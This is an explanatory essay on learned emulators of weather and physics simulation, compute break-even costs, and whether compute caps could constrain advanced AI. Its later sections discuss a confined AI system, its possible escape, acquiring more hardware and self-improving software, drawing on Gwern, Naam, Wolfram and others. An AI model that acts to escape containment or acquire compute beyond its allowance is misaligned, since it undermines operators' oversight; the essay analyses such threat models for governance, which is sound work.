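# Learned emulators of physical simulation and the limits of compute caps on AI

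## Simulation, learned emulators and compute caps

A learned emulator, or surrogate, is a neural network that predicts how a physical system behaves, using a small fraction of the computation needed to simulate it. Developers train it on data from simulations or measurements of the system. Routine use of emulators is most advanced in weather forecasting. Google reported in *WeatherNext 2* (2025) that its model makes each forecast in under a minute on a single TPU, a chip built for neural networks, while a physics-based model would need hours on a supercomputer. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began using its own AI models operationally in December 2025. One of them makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing resources that the agency's conventional model uses, according to the CBS News article *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast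 speed and accuracy*.

Savings of this size matter to AI governance because some proposals would control advanced AI by limiting computation. If a network can produce in seconds what took a supercomputer hours, limiting an AI system's hardware may not limit what it can do. Much depends on computation that the headline figures omit. Daryl Kleist, a deputy director at NOAA, told CBS News that the agency's percentages exclude training, and that the new models get much of their skill from data that older numerical models helped to produce.

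### Stepping equations forward on a grid

Brute-force simulation means computing a system's behaviour by stepping its known equations forward in time at fine resolution. To simulate a cube of air 100 metres on a side, for example, a modeller might divide it into a million cells, each one metre across, and give each cell a temperature, a pressure and a wind velocity. The computer uses the equations to calculate how each cell's values change over a very short time step, given the values in the neighbouring cells, then repeats the calculation for the next step. A method that calculates each new state directly from the old one is called explicit.

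In an explicit method, the time step must be short enough that nothing travels further than about one cell per step, or the calculation becomes unstable. This is the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition, which *Detailed assessment of calculating drag force with quantum computers* (2024) states as Δt ≤ Δx/u_max, where Δt is the time step, Δx the grid spacing and u_max the highest speed at which any effect moves. Sound crosses a one-metre cell of air in about three thousandths of a second, so a step of two thousandths is safe. One minute of simulated time then takes 30,000 steps, or 30 billion cell updates.

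Halving the spacing to 50 centimetres doubles the number of cells in each of three directions, giving eight million in all. The time step must also halve, which makes 60,000 steps. The total is 480 billion updates, 16 times as many as before. In general, the number of updates in a three-dimensional explicit simulation grows as 1/Δx⁴, so a grid ten times finer needs 10,000 times as many.

Weather models often need less than the full factor because they refine only the horizontal grid. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) calculates that halving the spacing then takes about eight times as much computation, because it doubles the grid points in each of two dimensions and the number of time steps. Climate modellers use a factor of about ten, since they usually also add some vertical detail or complexity. Using that factor, RealClimate (2022) estimated that standard climate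 models would need at least a million times more computation to reach one-kilometre resolution, at a time when effective computing capacity was growing about tenfold per decade.

### Training an emulator and running it

An emulator replaces the equations with a learned rule. A weather emulator is a network trained on pairs of atmospheric states six hours apart. It receives the first state and predicts the second. A training program measures the error, slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce it, and repeats this over a very large number of pairs. To make a forecast, the user feeds in the current state of the atmosphere, gets a prediction for six hours later, and feeds that prediction back in as the next input. Forty passes give a ten-day forecast.

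Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the rule as

x̂(t+Δt) = x(t) + f_θ(x(t), x(t−Δt), …)

Here x is the state, the hat marks a prediction, and f_θ is the change that the network with weights θ has learned to predict. The stability condition on explicit solvers does not apply to f_θ, so Δt can be far longer. Samudra, an ocean emulator, advances five days per step, while the simulation that produced its training data advances 15 minutes, so one pass of the network replaces 480 steps of the simulation. When Beucler and colleagues compared reported speeds across climate models, AI models looked systematically faster at a given grid spacing, but most of the gap disappeared once they accounted for the AI models' longer time steps. Their comparison is rough, since it mixes different hardware set-ups and excludes training, but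 it suggests that much of an emulator's speed comes from calculating less, by skipping intermediate moments and leaving out variables that the user does not need.

When an emulator is run repeatedly on its own output, any error in the first pass becomes part of the input to the second, and after enough passes the network may be working from states unlike any in its training data. Accuracy on the training examples does not guarantee accuracy on these *out-of-distribution* inputs. Many weather emulators drift into unrealistic climates or become unstable if left to run for several months.

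Where the training examples come from matters as much as the training method. The atmospheric emulator ACE has learned from the output of conventional atmosphere models, including one called SHiELD. At best it reproduces SHiELD, including its mistakes, so a good score against SHiELD doesn't prove that ACE is accurate about the Earth. GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather learn to forecast directly from observations, though even their data come partly from products that use physical modelling. Most weather emulators fall between these two approaches and train on *reanalyses*, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model.

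NOAA's system shows why the distinction matters. NOAA (2025) calls it an emulator of the agency's conventional forecast model, but found that it generally forecasts better than that model, except on the intensity of tropical cyclones. A faithful copy could not do better than the original, so the extra skill presumably comes from the training data. These include European analyses and reanalysis as well as NOAA's own, and therefore carry information from measurements that the conventional model's equations do not contain.

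An AI system under a compute limit could in principle use computation to generate its own simulated examples until it reached the limit. It could not produce measurements this way, because they require instruments and time in the outside world.

### When the up-front cost pays off

Amortisation means paying a large cost once, in data and training, so that each later answer is cheap. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many answers the user needs. The break-even number of runs is

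N* = (data cost + training cost) / (cost per simulation − cost per emulator run)

*Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) develops this measure from a suggestion by McGreivy and Hakim (2024). In an invented example, one simulation takes 10 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), the developers run 1,000 simulations to make training data, training takes another 2,000 GPU-hours, and each emulator run takes 0.01 GPU-hours. Then N* = (10,000 + 2,000) / (10 − 0.01), or about 1,200 runs.

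| Runs needed | Simulation only (GPU-hours) | Emulator, all costs counted (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 12,001 |
| 1,202 | 12,020 | 12,012 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 12,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 22,000 |

Each emulator run uses a thousandth of the compute of a simulation, but someone who needs 10,000 runs reduces their total compute only by a factor of about eight. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, a widely used emulator design. In that paper's showcase application, a 440-fold speed-up per run shrinks to about 1.5-fold once data and training are included. Huang, Wang and colleagues also point out that if each training example takes at least as much compute as one ordinary simulation, the number of runs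 needed to break even always exceeds the number of training examples, because the developers have already used at least that many simulations' worth of compute before the emulator's first run.

The compute per simulation is the term most open to abuse. An emulator is usually less accurate than the fine-grid simulation it learned from, and a coarser-grid simulation is also less accurate but uses much less compute. Zhang and colleagues therefore set this term to the least compute an ordinary simulation needs to match the emulator's error. In the invented example, if a coarse simulation that takes 1 GPU-hour is as accurate as the emulator, break-even rises to about 12,100 runs. If the matching simulation uses no more compute than an emulator run, the emulator never saves compute overall. Zhang and colleagues found this for one network on a standard test equation.

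Measured break-even points vary widely, from hundreds of runs to hundreds of thousands. For two problems in radiation transport, *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026) reports break-even points of 917 and 781 high-resolution simulations. For the second problem, the figure is about 15,300 when the emulator is compared with a low-resolution solver. *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025) reports that an emulator of contact between rough surfaces needed about 15,900 runs to break even, nearly all of them to offset the computation used to generate data. Zhang and colleagues found that the simple equations common in research benchmarks can require hundreds of thousands of runs, while flows past several obstacles typically required a few thousand. On the harder problems they tested, the computation needed for the matching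 simulation rose much faster than the computation needed to run the network. Emulators therefore broke even soonest where simulation took the most computation, although their errors were also larger there.

### Counting and capping computation

AI policy usually measures computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines one as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. The break-even studies mostly measure time instead. Zhang and colleagues chose seconds because conventional solvers spend much of their time moving data, which a count of operations misses. A saving in hours therefore does not translate exactly into a saving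 in FLOP.

Training compute is the number of operations used to build a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards. Regulators have relied on training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain that training compute correlates reasonably well with a model's capabilities and that developers can estimate it in advance. They add that this link has weakened as newer models use more inference compute to reason at length before answering.

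A compute cap can limit a system's total operations, their rate, or the hardware it may use. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes mechanisms for each in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), including chips that stop working when a metered allowance runs out and chips that can connect only to an approved list of others. Halving the grid spacing in the earlier simulation uses 16 times as much of the allowance under a cap on total operations. Under a cap on the rate, the simulation can still finish, but it takes 16 times as long if it was already running at the limit. On fixed hardware it may not run at all, since eight times as many cells need about eight times as much memory.

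An emulator complicates the accounting because most of its computation may happen before the cap applies. In the invented example, the 12,000 GPU-hours of data generation and training could all be in the past, and the capped system would use only 0.01 GPU-hours per answer. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes counting every computation that could have changed a given output. That total would include the simulations behind an emulator's training data, which a limit covering only the machine that now runs the system would miss.

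A compute cap should constrain a contained system most, meaning an AI system confined to fixed hardware and to the data, tools and experiments its operators supply. Such a system cannot rent more chips or send a hard calculation elsewhere, but it can still use whatever training has put into its weights, and it can look for ways to calculate that use less compute.

### Emulators and better algorithms

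Learning an emulator and finding a better algorithm are different ways to reduce the computation a problem takes, though they are easily confused. A better algorithm solves the same problem in fewer operations. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes 999,999 additions, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the exact sum for any n in three operations and needs no training data. An emulator, such as a network trained on the sums up to 1,000, might give a good approximation for 700, but its answer for a million should not be trusted.

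*Implicit* methods solve for the new values of all cells together. This frees them from the limit on the time step that explicit methods face, but each step takes much more computation. *A scalable multidimensional fully implicit solver for Hall magnetohydrodynamics* (2024) describes an implicit solver for plasmas, which are electrically conducting gases. The explicit method was faster on small grids, but the implicit solver overtook it somewhere between 256 × 256 and 512 × 512 cells. This speedup involved no neural network and no change to the equations.

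A better solver can also weaken the case for an emulator. If the simulation in the invented example needed a tenth of the compute for the same accuracy, the training data would take 1,000 GPU-hours to generate instead of 10,000. But the emulator would need about 3,000 runs to break even instead of about 1,200, because each avoided simulation would save less compute.

Under a compute cap, an emulator helps with the family of problems it was trained on, while a better algorithm makes the same compute go further on every problem it applies to. Neither is always available. Some processes may be computationally irreducible, which means that no method finds their outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Finding a better algorithm also takes computation, so a cap might slow the search, though the evidence on how much is patchy. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation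 in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tallies both the total operations and the hardware capacity used in the experiments that produced a set of AI techniques, but for several of them the computation was either negligible or impossible to establish from the original papers.

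## The view that intelligence can stand in for computation

Many people who worry about advanced AI think that a sufficiently intelligent system could manage with far less computation than brute force would need. They have made much of their case in reply to the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, who argued in early 2014 that the problems worth solving get harder too quickly for a smarter machine to gain much.

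### Naam's argument from steep scaling

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still, each in less time than the last. He objected that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". Chemistry was his main example. Modelling a molecule exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and beyond a few electrons this takes so much computation that nobody attempts it. Chemists use approximations instead. In the fastest and least accurate of these, the work grows as N², where N is the size of the system. Computing power per dollar had risen by a factor of trillions since the field began in the 1950s, yet protein folding, the behaviour of drugs in the body and the design of new materials were still hard problems.

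Under a compute cap, steep scaling limits how much a more efficient method can increase the size of the problems a system can solve. Suppose the largest problem a capped system can solve has size 100, and the system then finds a method that does the same work with a thousandth or a millionth of the operations. The table gives the largest problem it can solve afterwards.

| Operations grow as | After a 1,000-fold saving | After a million-fold saving |
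|---|---|---|
| N | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| N² | about 3,160 | 100,000 |
| N³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ᴺ | about 110 | about 120 |

If the important problems are like those in the bottom row, even a brilliant saving buys very little.

Naam applied the same reasoning to designing intelligence. If that is an N² problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could add a further 19%, and the total gain would approach a doubling. In this model, each improvement factor is the square root of the one before (2^(1/2) ≈ 1.41, then 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), and their product is 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2. If difficulty grows as the k-th power of intelligence, the total gain is a factor of 2^(1/(k−1)), or 41% for k = 3. At k = 1, intelligence doubles every generation without limit.

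The result therefore depends on k, whose value Naam assumes. His real-world evidence is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, without any takeoff. The time its chips took to double in power stayed roughly constant. But steady doubling is exponential growth, which is faster than his N² model allows, and the model also leaves out a company's ability to hire more people and buy more machines. In an early reply, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, the novelist William Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, because he saw both as involving a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

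### What hardness theorems cover

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gives a much fuller answer in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which reconstructs the sceptic's case as a chain of premises. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to difficult complexity classes, meaning that the work they require grows quickly with their size. Agents can therefore solve only small instances of these tasks, and the best agent solves instances only slightly larger than its rivals do. Those larger instances bring only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but regards each premise as "either questionable or false".

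The theorems behind the opening premises are narrower than they sound. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves all instances of an NP-hard problem in a number of steps that grows only as a power of their size. This limit applies to methods that give the exact answer on every instance, including the worst, and it rests on conjectures that could turn out to be false.

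Gwern's main example is the travelling-salesman problem, which Naam had listed as exponentially difficult. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. Fifty cities allow about 3 × 10⁶² tours, too many to check one by one. Yet researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

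Nobody knows the shortest world tour, but researchers can judge how close they are because a program called Concorde proves a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page credits Keld Helsgaun with a tour, found in December 2003, that was at most 0.076% longer than the optimum. Further work up to 2007 narrowed the gap by less than 0.03 percentage points. As Gwern says, the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation. Difficulty doesn't depend only on size. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a remaining gap of 0.024% for 71,009 cities in China, although that instance is smaller than the one researchers solved exactly.

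Bill Cook, a mathematician who works on the traveling salesman problem, objects to the popular belief that the problem's hardness puts realistic examples out of reach. In *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, he says that people who believe this overlook nearly 70 years of mathematical study. In 1949 Julia Robinson gave 50 cities as an example of a moderately large problem. Now, according to the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju*, researchers can use the solver Concorde to find the optimal tour of 2,141 stops without adjusting its settings. On the largest instances they still have to change methods by hand during the calculation. So intelligence did replace a vast amount of computation here, but it took a whole research field several decades, with the help of computers.

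Besides exactness, a problem-solver can give up good performance in the worst case. Satisfiability problems involve determining whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. They are NP-hard in general, but Gwern cites a planning program that solved one with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting setup time. A problem-solver can also give up certainty. If a randomised test wrongly accepts a bad answer a quarter of the time, 20 independent runs will all accept it less than once in a trillion times. Another option is to specialise. General methods that sort a list of n items by comparing them need about n log n steps, whereas a method designed for whole numbers in a limited range needs only about n.

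A learned emulator makes several of these concessions at once. It gives approximate answers, it specialises in cases like those in its training data, and developers usually judge it by its average error. These concessions help explain how emulation can succeed on problems that are intractable to solve exactly. They also indicate that emulation should fail where a user needs exact answers or cares about rare cases.

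Cryptography is the clearest example, since its designers choose problems whose typical instances are hard. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because a theorem about all instances does not rule out solving or avoiding a particular one. But its discussion thread includes the prediction that a superintelligence could not break some cryptographic algorithms. Gwern responds to such cases by changing the problem. He notes that the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware bugs and has obtained keys by legal orders or theft, so it often did not need to break the encryption itself.

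### Speed, small advantages and compounding

Complexity classes also ignore *constant factors*, the differences in speed that do not depend on the size of the problem. Better code or specialised chips can make one agent a thousand times faster than another, even if their running times grow equally steeply with problem size. Gwern argues that gains of several orders of magnitude are possible, and that they let an agent handle inputs several times larger. The table above supports this for problems whose running time grows as a power of N. With N³ growth, a thousandfold gain allows a problem ten times the size. With exponential growth, the same gain adds only about ten units to a problem of any size, so Naam's point stands in that case unless approximation helps.

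The remaining premises concern what a small advantage is worth. Gwern points out that a shipping company may gain a lot by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes, because its profit margin is only a few percent of revenue. Advantages can also accumulate. He compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882, with Komodo, a 2016 program rated 3358. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game, which becomes a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match if draws are ignored.

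Compounding is less helpful in long calculations because errors also accumulate. A method that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. Naam had raised a related concern, that a fast approximate method might give his self-improving AI a wrong answer.

Gwern's broadest argument is that diminishing returns are already normal. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, yet together they had enormous consequences. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that computational hardness limits human brains as much as computers. An AI would need only better rules of thumb than people have, not perfect solutions, to outperform them. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity theory keeps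 AI near the human level. It does less to show that an AI could do without computation, since humans needed 113 times as many neurons as cats for their greater abilities.

### The protein-folding example

People who think intelligence can stand in for computation now often cite protein folding, one of Naam's examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long used it to illustrate what a very intelligent system might work out. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could solve folding without "planet-sized supercomputers", and adds that "one hears less of this after the advent of AlphaFold 2".

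AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its success refutes the claim that useful predictions require simulating every atom on impossibly large machines. The hardness results for folding never justified that claim. They concern finding the lowest-energy shape for arbitrary sequences in simplified models, whereas evolution has selected the proteins in living cells partly because they fold reliably. Folding provides no special way to solve NP-hard problems, so a protein that folds within seconds cannot be as hard as the worst case.

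It is less clear how far the example extends beyond proteins. AlphaFold 2's saving in computation depended on learning from a large stock of protein shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. Yudkowsky's critics were wrong about the supercomputers, but the episode doesn't show that reasoning alone could have replaced them.

### Prediction, control and room above humans

Some systems are hard to predict however clever the method. For these, proponents of the view argue instead that an agent can often change what it cannot predict. Gwern quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann. In Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture on weather prediction from about 1950, von Neumann promised to predict the stable processes and added, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Gwern notes that von Neumann may not have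 used these words.

Engineers often avoid a difficult computation by changing the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines or barcodes that its owners put on the floor. An engineer who cannot calculate when a crack will spread can replace the part early. Designers, unlike forecasters, can also choose which case to solve. A chemist who needs one good molecule can search only among those whose behaviour is easy to calculate. That may sharply reduce the computation required, provided that the easy cases include a good design.

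In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) accepts that small errors grow and that predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements and computation. He argues that this tells us little about AI, because nothing suggests that humans are close to the limit of what can be predicted.

Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events. After the first year, its top performers, the "superforecasters", had an average error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's 100 days ahead. He reasons that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else, since some spent only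 a few hours a day on many questions. If so, better judgement tripled the useful range of a forecast without anything like an exponential increase in effort.

These forecasters did better than the average participant, and it would be surprising if the best humans had reached the limit of possible accuracy. But their results are little evidence of how much more accurate forecasts could become. Sotala mentions that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. He also expects much of an AI's advantage to come from running far larger simulations than people can hold in their heads, which he says would need either more hardware or more efficient software.

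### When the hardware is fixed

That dependence on hardware is the weakest point in the case, and Gwern's essay has the same weakness. One of his replies is that a powerful agent can always use more resources. He argues that self-improvement stalls in Naam's model only because the model holds computation fixed. If each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, the AI can acquire more. Gwern does consider an AI confined to a single computer, but dismisses it by asking "how intelligent could such an AI possibly be if it can't get out?"

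The question assumes that the system can escape, which depends on its security and on what its operators let it access, as well as on its intelligence. A compute cap is mainly concerned with a confined system, and Gwern's objection to Naam largely does not apply to one, because its supply of computation is fixed, even if that is an unrealistic assumption about the whole economy.

Several of Gwern's other replies still apply to a confined system. It can approximate, use randomness, exploit the regularities of typical cases and write faster code. But it cannot build specialised chips or a quantum computer, and each extra copy of itself must share the same hardware. It also has little control over its surroundings. It can recommend lines on the warehouse floor, but somebody else has to paint them, and it cannot steal a key from a machine it has no connection to. In the discussion under *10 quick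 takes about AGI*, one participant argues that a superintelligence needn't succeed at the first attempt because it could run more trials, but similarly concedes an exception for a system so well contained that it gets only one.

Another difficulty is getting feedback. Sotala notes that an AI can perfectly simulate chess, whose rules are complete, but needs outside data to check its predictions about people. He thinks existing records could supply much of this data, so the records a contained system can access might matter as much as its processor speed.

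The system might still improve its own software enough to make up for fixed hardware. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes an analysis of that loop, in which better software gets more out of each operation and so makes more software research possible. If the returns to research exceed a certain threshold, software efficiency doubles faster and faster on the same machines, at least until returns decline. Below the threshold, each doubling takes longer than the last, much as in Naam's model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, also allows for both outcomes, covering gains that explode, gains that only multiply the speed of progress and gains that quickly fizzle out. Gwern's own conclusion is compatible with any of these. He writes that anyone trying to limit an AI through its computing resources would need to work out how more efficient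 algorithms and use of data translate into performance across many tasks, and what further resources the system could reach.

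## The view that some computation cannot be skipped

People who doubt that intelligence can replace computation have other arguments besides Naam's about steep scaling. Some processes may have no shortcut, and some questions may have no answer in the data that an AI has. Writers who take this view often conflate four barriers. A calculation may consist of steps that a computer has to carry out in order. A search may have too many possibilities to try. A system may be chaotic, so that small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. Finally, the forecaster may lack some fact about the particular system.

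These barriers respond very differently to extra computation. The table gives a rough idea of what a thousandfold increase would buy against each one.

| Barrier | Example | Gain from 1,000 times more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible steps | Running a simple program that has no known shortcut | 1,000 times as many steps if the processor is faster, but perhaps none from adding processors |
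| Steeply growing search | Finding the right combination of yes-or-no choices by trying them all | About ten more choices |
| Chaos | Forecasting the weather on a distant day from imperfect measurements | None, once measurement error is the limit |
| Missing information | Stating the result of a coin toss that nobody recorded | None |

### Steps without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has long argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning they have no substantial shortcut. His usual examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. A rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours, and applying the rule to every cell produces the next row.

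Under one such rule, a cell turns black if any of the three cells is black. Starting from a single black cell, the row has 2t + 1 black cells after t steps, so we can describe the millionth row without working out the others. Under another, called Rule 110, a cell turns black unless the three cells are all white, all black, or black followed by two whites. This rule is hardly more complicated, but it produces intricate patterns. Nobody knows a comparable formula for them, or any other way to find a distant row without calculating the rows before it.

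*Can AI Solve Science?* (Wolfram, 2024) extends this to nature as a whole by treating every physical process as a computation. Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence holds that the computations in natural systems, human brains and AIs are at most equivalent in sophistication. The principle therefore rules out a predictor that could reliably skip steps in a system's computation, since it would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system. He concludes that AI will never solve all of science. The principle is a broad hypothesis, and mathematicians have proved only narrower results. The argument also has a gap, because two equally sophisticated computations can take very different numbers of steps to reach the same answer.

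Wolfram holds that every irreducible system still contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that take limited work to predict. Science has always concentrated on these. Neural networks might find pockets that people have missed, since they can train on data that human senses never receive, such as the motions of molecules. He suspects that networks that predict protein structure already have.

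In Wolfram's terms, a successful emulator uses a pocket of computational reducibility. His theory therefore allows for emulators that save enormous amounts of computation, but it gives no way to tell in advance which systems have pockets that cover what users need to know. He wrote in 2024 that tomorrow's rain might or might not be predictable in this way. The emulators that weather agencies now use suggest that much of what people want from a forecast can be predicted this way.

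### What Wolfram's networks could not predict

Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts through a cellular automaton. His network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and he trained it on 32 million examples of patterns 64 cells wide. The network received the top half of each pattern and had to continue it. It did well where the pattern was simple, but where it was complicated the continuation was often only "vaguely right", and small errors led to larger ones further down. More training helped, though Wolfram thought the improvement was probably levelling off.

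In another experiment, a small network had to compress each pattern into two numbers and then rebuild it. After training on 10 million images from a single rule, it produced only very rough copies. A third network received the starting positions and velocities of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, and had to predict their entire paths at once. Its predictions were adequate for simple paths and got worse as the paths became more tangled.

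Wolfram's evidence of irreducibility from the three-body failure is weak, because the networks were small and their failure to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists. The 59-layer network also carries out many steps, which it could in principle have used to apply the automaton's rule several times. Its errors may reflect what training happened to find. Wolfram acknowledges in his notes that better engineering could dramatically improve such results and might even change his broad conclusions.

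A network can learn an automaton's rule perfectly without learning to skip ahead. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that predicted a single step of Rule 110 with 100% accuracy at every row length tested. Because each step is exact, errors don't accumulate over many steps. But the network still has to run once for every step, as an ordinary program would, so a computer under a compute cap would gain nothing from it.

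Irreducible work can also limit how fast a computation finishes, which a count of total operations does not measure. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, distinguish problems that many processors can share from "inherently serial" ones, in which each step needs the result of the step before. In their Sudoku example, solving many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. A chain of a billion dependent steps, each lasting a billionth of a second, takes one second whether there is one processor or a million.

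Liu and colleagues propose that cellular automata, the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering are all inherently serial, meaning that some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones. A language model that makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers cannot solve such problems in general. A model that writes out its reasoning can, because each written step becomes part of the input to the next. A limit on running time would therefore stop a system from working slowly through a long chain of reasoning, but a cap on hardware might do little to prevent it.

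They note that their hypothesis concerns problems in general, so many cases that arise in practice may be easier. They also note that an approximate answer that takes fewer dependent steps may be good enough. Emulators such as Samudra depend on this when they replace many simulation steps with one pass through a network.

### Searches that grow too fast

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives a simple example of a search that grows steeply. An employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs, but finding a group that qualifies is hard. Even among 1,000 people there are more than 10²⁶³ possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Unlike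 a chain of dependent steps, this work can be split across processors, but no realistic number of them would be enough.

Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, including the travelling-salesman problem. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open, though most researchers believe there is none.

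Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, wants hardness of this kind to replace intelligence as the main idea in debates about AI risk. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), he objects that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits. Complexity theory classifies a problem by the best possible method for solving it, so its results apply to any solver, however clever. He proposes building obstacles for AI the way cryptographers build ciphers, so that getting past one requires solving a hard problem. Even if nobody does this, he expects natural hard problems to constrain AI, as they do humans.

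Adams admits that nobody has proved P and NP to be different, and that he hasn't worked out how to use cryptography to make AI safe. His idea is most convincing where somebody has designed the obstacle. Natural obstacles are less reliable because an AI may need only a good approximation, and Adams doesn't identify any dangerous goal that requires an exact solution to a hard problem. Fortnow, who studies computational hardness, says in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, except for breaking codes, researchers are running out of real-world problems that they would still need P to equal NP to solve.

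Some of the theory has also given way since Adams wrote. In October 2026 an AI from the company OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. This conjecture concerned 3-SAT, a satisfiability problem in which each condition involves three variables. It held that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some constant above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, which is roughly

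2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the conjecture. It shrinks very slowly, however. Going from a million variables to a trillion reduces it by only about a tenth, and Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use. The refutation does more damage to the theory than to the practical barrier, since many other hardness results assumed that the conjecture was true.

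In Wolfram's version of the search barrier, a process with many possible moves at each stage may have no shortcut that avoids following every branch. He expected this to limit how much AI could help at the frontiers of mathematics. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI's AI had solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of the problems it was given. The barrier may well explain some of the failures, but it left far more room for success than Wolfram expected.

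The number of possibilities can also be a poor guide to how hard a search is, as one of Wolfram's own experiments shows. He wanted a cellular automaton whose pattern would die out after exactly 50 steps. Starting from a random rule, his program made small random changes and kept whichever version came closest. With three colours, a rule has 27 entries, which gives about 8 × 10¹² possible rules. Only one of the runs he shows found a solution. With four colours, a rule has 64 entries, which gives about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules, yet more of the runs succeeded. The larger space offered more ways to improve a rule, so the program got stuck less often.

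### Chaos and the low ceiling

Some predictions would be impossible even with unlimited computation. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider an AI with arbitrarily high intelligence and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics. They argue that no real intelligence could know the present exactly, unlike the one the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew every force and the position of every object and could therefore calculate the whole future. Instruments have finite precision, outside influences disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add uncertainty at the smallest scales. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty grows exponentially until it affects things people can see.

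On this view, some tasks have a low ceiling. A superintelligence could not beat a competent adult at tic-tac-toe, because the adult already plays almost perfectly. It would also be little better than a person at forecasting a chaotic system far ahead, because nobody can do that well.

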